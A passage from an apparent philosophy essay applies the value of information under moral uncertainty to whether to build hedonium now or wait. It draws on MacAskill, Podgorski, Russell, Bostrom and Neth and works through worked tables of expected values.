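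Irreversibility matters to a maximizer of expected choiceworthiness only because it prevents her from acting on later evidence. Whether she should wait therefore depends on how much she expects that evidence to improve her choice and how much value she expects to lose by delaying.

### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected value of choosing with it minus the expected value of choosing without it. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Jonny, who can rent a beach stall for $10. If it is sunny, he will sell fifty ice cream cones at a profit of $1 each before rent, and if it rains he will sell none. At even odds, renting the stall earns him $15 on average. With a perfect forecast he would rent it only for sunny days and earn $20 on average, so the forecast is worth $5. It would be worth nothing if he planned to rent the stall regardless. If all the sums were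 ten times larger, the forecast would be worth $50.

They think the same method applies to moral information, meaning anything that should change someone's beliefs about a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience. In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million. She could spend it on bed nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or on moving hens out of cages, which would do as much good as 3.8 million such years if hens' welfare counts for a certain amount. She gives that only 1 percent credence, so helping the hens has an expected value of 38,000 years, and she should buy the nets. But if she could find out for certain whether the hens matter that much, she would have a 1 percent chance of doing 3.7 million years' more good. That makes the information worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million. If the money for finding out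 had to come from the $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to 27 percent of it.

### Building now or finding out first

Hedonium is a similar long shot. Suppose again that the rich-lives future is worth 1 on both theories, that hedonium is worth k if everything it needs is true and otherwise 0, and that the compounded credence, p × q, is 0.006. (These figures, like all those for hedonium below, are illustrations.) If k is 1,000:

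Build hedonium now = 0.006 × 1,000 = 6

Find out first, then choose = (0.006 × 1,000) + (0.994 × 1) = 6.994

The information is worth 0.994, because she would choose rich lives instead in the 99.4 percent of cases where hedonium is worthless. She should wait if the delay loses less than about 14 percent of the value of whatever she then chooses. If k is 100, hedonium scores 0.6, so rich lives are the better choice today. Choosing after she finds out is worth 0.6 + 0.994 = 1.594, so she should wait unless the delay loses more than about 37 percent of that value.

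| k | Build hedonium now | Choose rich lives now | Find out first | Largest loss from delay she should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.054 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.594 | 37% |
| 167 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 | 6.994 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000.994 | 0.017% |

Information is worth most, relative to the stakes, when the choice is closest. When k is above 167, only bad news about hedonium could change her mind. When k is a million, she would give up very little to get that news, because the rich lives it might save carry little weight in her calculation.

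She doesn't need to settle both the ethics and the science. Learning either that total hedonism is false or that the design doesn't work is enough to stop her, so the second answer adds little to the first. If k is 1,000, p is 0.1, and the design has a 6 percent chance of working whichever moral theory is true, waiting is worth 6.9 when she learns only whether total hedonism is true and 6.94 when she learns only whether the design works.

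These calculations treat the design as fixed, but engineers could improve it during the wait. If waiting raised q from 0.06 to 0.5, hedonium's expected value would rise from 6 to 50 without any progress in ethics, and she should accept a loss of up to 88 percent to wait, however large k is. Someone with very high hopes for hedonium therefore has a strong reason to wait for better engineering, even though she has little reason to wait for progress in ethics.

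### How the usual rule undervalues learning

Finding out first is an unusual option because its outcome depends on which moral theory is true. Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* shows that the usual form of MEC goes wrong with such options. In Podgorski's example, an honest angel who knows what is good leaves Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. The box contains one of two creatures, and she thinks each equally likely. She is also evenly divided between two theories. One values releasing the first creature at 1 and the second at −2, and the other reverses these values. Opening the box therefore scores −0.5 on both theories, so under MEC she should leave it shut. Yet she knows that opening it will turn out well whichever theory is true. Podgorski proposes scoring an option on each theory using the probabilities she would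 have if that theory were true. Opening the box then scores 1 on both.

The same mistake would make waiting look worse than building now. If k is 1,000, finding out first has only a 0.6 percent chance of ending in working hedonium, so it scores about 7 on total hedonism and just under 1 on the rival theory. With 10 percent credence in hedonism, the average is about 1.6, far below the score of 6 for building now. On Podgorski's method, if hedonism is true, she will build hedonium whenever the design works, which scores 60.94. If the rival theory is true, she will choose rich lives, which scores 1. The average is 6.994, as above.

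Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, arrives at a similar correction by asking what a rule must be like if free information about moral or other norms is always worth having. He proves that the rule must give some weight to every theory in which a person has credence, if only to break ties. My Favourite Theory gives no weight to any theory but the favourite. Suppose someone who follows it has 90 percent credence in the rival theory. If the rival theory is true, research will only confirm her choice of rich lives, so My Favourite Theory gives her no reason to spend even a penny on finding out whether she is wrong.

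But Russell also found that always welcoming normative information can mean refusing information about ordinary facts. Suppose Rico can keep 23 units for certain or take a gamble that depends on two coin tosses and on which of two decision theories is true, one risk-neutral and the other risk-averse. The gamble scores 23 on the first theory and 22 on the second, so he should keep his 23 units. If he learned how the first coin landed, though, the gamble would still score 23 on the first theory but at least 24 on the second, whichever way the coin fell, so he would gamble. Since he can foresee this, he should refuse to look at the coin.

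Russell finds the conflict puzzling and doesn't decide which principle to give up. The conflict need not arise if the theories disagree only about how good outcomes are, as total hedonism and its rival do here. But a chooser who thinks that risk aversion might be rational can no longer assume that every free piece of moral and scientific research is worth having. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, sets aside information about value and gives a simpler reason why learning the correct decision theory can be worthless, which is that it might make every option look worse without changing which is best.

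### Evidence that settles little

Philosophical argument is unlikely to give a perfect answer about hedonism. In the foundation example, if it favours the truth 90 percent of the time, the foundation's head should spend up to 18.5 percent of her budget on it. At 75 percent reliability she should spend up to 2.9 percent, and at 70 percent nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever the philosophers concluded. The next table applies the same reasoning to hedonium, assuming the evidence is equally reliable whether or not all the claims that the case for hedonium depends on are true.

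| Reliability of the evidence | Largest acceptable loss, k = 100 | Largest acceptable loss, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 14% |
| 90% | 30% | 5% |
| 75% | 16% | None |
| 60% | None | None |

If k is 100, evidence would change her choice only by raising the compounded credence above 1 percent. A favourable result at 75 percent reliability would do this, since it raises the credence from 0.6 to 1.8 percent. If k is 1,000, evidence would have to lower the credence below 0.1 percent, and an unfavourable result at the same reliability lowers it only to 0.2 percent. She would then build hedonium whatever the result, so waiting for it would be a waste.

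MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating how reliable moral inquiry is from how often study has changed one's mind and how much it improved one's decisions. Tarsney objected that these changes may show overconfidence, not learning. MacAskill and colleagues reply that self-interest and conformity also make people too slow to change their views. Both points seem right, which makes the method hard to use. The record on hedonism isn't encouraging, because philosophers have disputed it since antiquity and about one in eight still lean towards it. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the world has hardly tried, probably spending less than 0.05 percent of its income on asking what we ought to do.

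If waiting has only a 10 percent chance of bringing a decisive answer and she otherwise learns nothing, she should accept a loss of up to about 1.6 percent when k is 1,000, or 5.6 percent when k is 100. Whether she should wait therefore depends on how quickly delay destroys value.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. His most cautious estimate, which assumes everyone is biological, is more than ten trillion for each second of delay in settling our local supercluster. If people can run on computers, the estimate is about 10^29 per second.

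Yet Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and we could realistically change the start of settlement only by years or decades. He calculated that lowering the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, avoiding a 14 percent loss would justify a delay of at least 140 million years, avoiding a 1.6 percent loss at least 16 million, and avoiding even the 0.017 percent loss for a k of a million about 170,000. A pause of a thousand years would lose around a millionth of the total.

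The main danger in waiting is therefore that something will go wrong in the meantime. If waiting added a 1 percent risk per century of losing everything, the 14 percent would be gone after about 15 centuries. Only the risk that building hedonium now would avoid should count, and a civilization could reduce that risk by settling many star systems before deciding what to do with them. The EA Forum's wiki describes a related dispute between people who want to speed up progress and people who think where we end up matters more than how fast we get there. Bostrom's arithmetic supports the second group's view if value grows with resources.

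The case for waiting is less decisive on person-affecting views. Bostrom says speed matters too on these views, because people alive today benefit only if new technology arrives before they die. But they need longer lives and a share of nearby resources, so they would lose little from delaying the decision about distant galaxies.

The same arithmetic could keep her waiting almost forever. With k at 1,000, waiting another century loses about 0.0000006 units, so she should wait as long as the chance of a decisive answer in that century is above roughly 1 in 1.7 million. But if each century of waiting adds a 0.1 percent risk of losing everything, the chance of an answer has to exceed about 0.6 percent, and in a stalled debate it might well be lower.

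### Who decides after the wait

Waiting also leaves the decision to someone else. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never hurts an expected-value maximizer. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* points out that this theorem assumes she is certain to respond to evidence as her present credences require. Without that certainty, rationality can require her to refuse free and relevant information.

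Few people could be certain that their successors thousands of years from now would act on the evidence. People who had lived rich lives for that long might refuse to build hedonium even with proof that it would be best. With k at 1,000, building now is better than waiting if the chance of refusal is above about 17 percent. With k at 100, building now is never better, because the chooser would pick rich lives today anyway. The fear that successors will refuse is therefore a reason to hurry only for someone who already favours hedonium. Her opponents have the same reason to hurry if they fear that hedonists will take over.

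MacAskill thinks committing now to a particular vision of the future would be a great mistake, since we have almost no idea what the best one looks like. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state of society in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions reflectively. One of his proposals for keeping options open is to make commitments explicitly temporary. He also thinks choices with very lasting effects are likely to come soon, so we can't assume that doing nothing will keep options open.

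People could wait by choosing a rich-lives future, settling the galaxies and leaving the question of hedonium to later generations. But once billions of people live in a galaxy, converting it to hedonium means killing them or persuading them to have no successors. Barring settlement in some galaxies would avoid this, but those galaxies would stay empty, and people would have to enforce the rule for as long as the question remained open.

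### Mixing designs as a test

Someone worried about choosing the wrong design might build several. Suppose one design suits a theory of consciousness that has a probability of 0.3, and another suits a rival theory that has a probability of 0.2. Splitting the galaxies evenly between them, instead of using only the first, lowers the chance of total failure from 70 to 50 percent, but it also lowers the expected value from 0.3 to 0.25 of what a working design would produce in every galaxy. Someone maximizing expected value should use only the first design, unless building the second would teach her something.

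A trial could use very few resources. Even a whole galaxy is one 20-billionth of the total, and we would probably learn as much from a few minds on one computer. But hedonium couldn't report how it felt. If the theories disagree about whether a simple system is conscious, watching it run won't show which is right, because it would behave the same way whether or not it felt anything.

Engineers could learn more by adding the circuit to a mind that can talk, such as a volunteer's brain, and asking whether life felt better. A report that the circuit felt wonderful in an intact brain wouldn't show that it feels anything on its own, so they could then briefly shut down other parts of the mind and ask again afterwards. But a volunteer who remembered nothing might have felt nothing or might have forgotten.

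Tests would still be useful if they showed only whether the design, if conscious, would feel as good as intended. The chooser had given this a probability of 0.2. With k at 1,000, finding out first is worth 6.8, and she should accept a loss of up to about 12 percent to do so. She would get most of the benefit of perfect information without settling which theory of consciousness is true.

Volunteers' experiences might also count as moral information. Someone who had felt the bliss might decide that nothing else matters, or she might miss her friends and decide that hedonism is false. Her testimony would be hard to interpret, though, because a circuit that made her crave more could produce the same enthusiasm without much pleasure. A faulty circuit might also hurt her, which is a reason to begin with a few volunteers for a few seconds.
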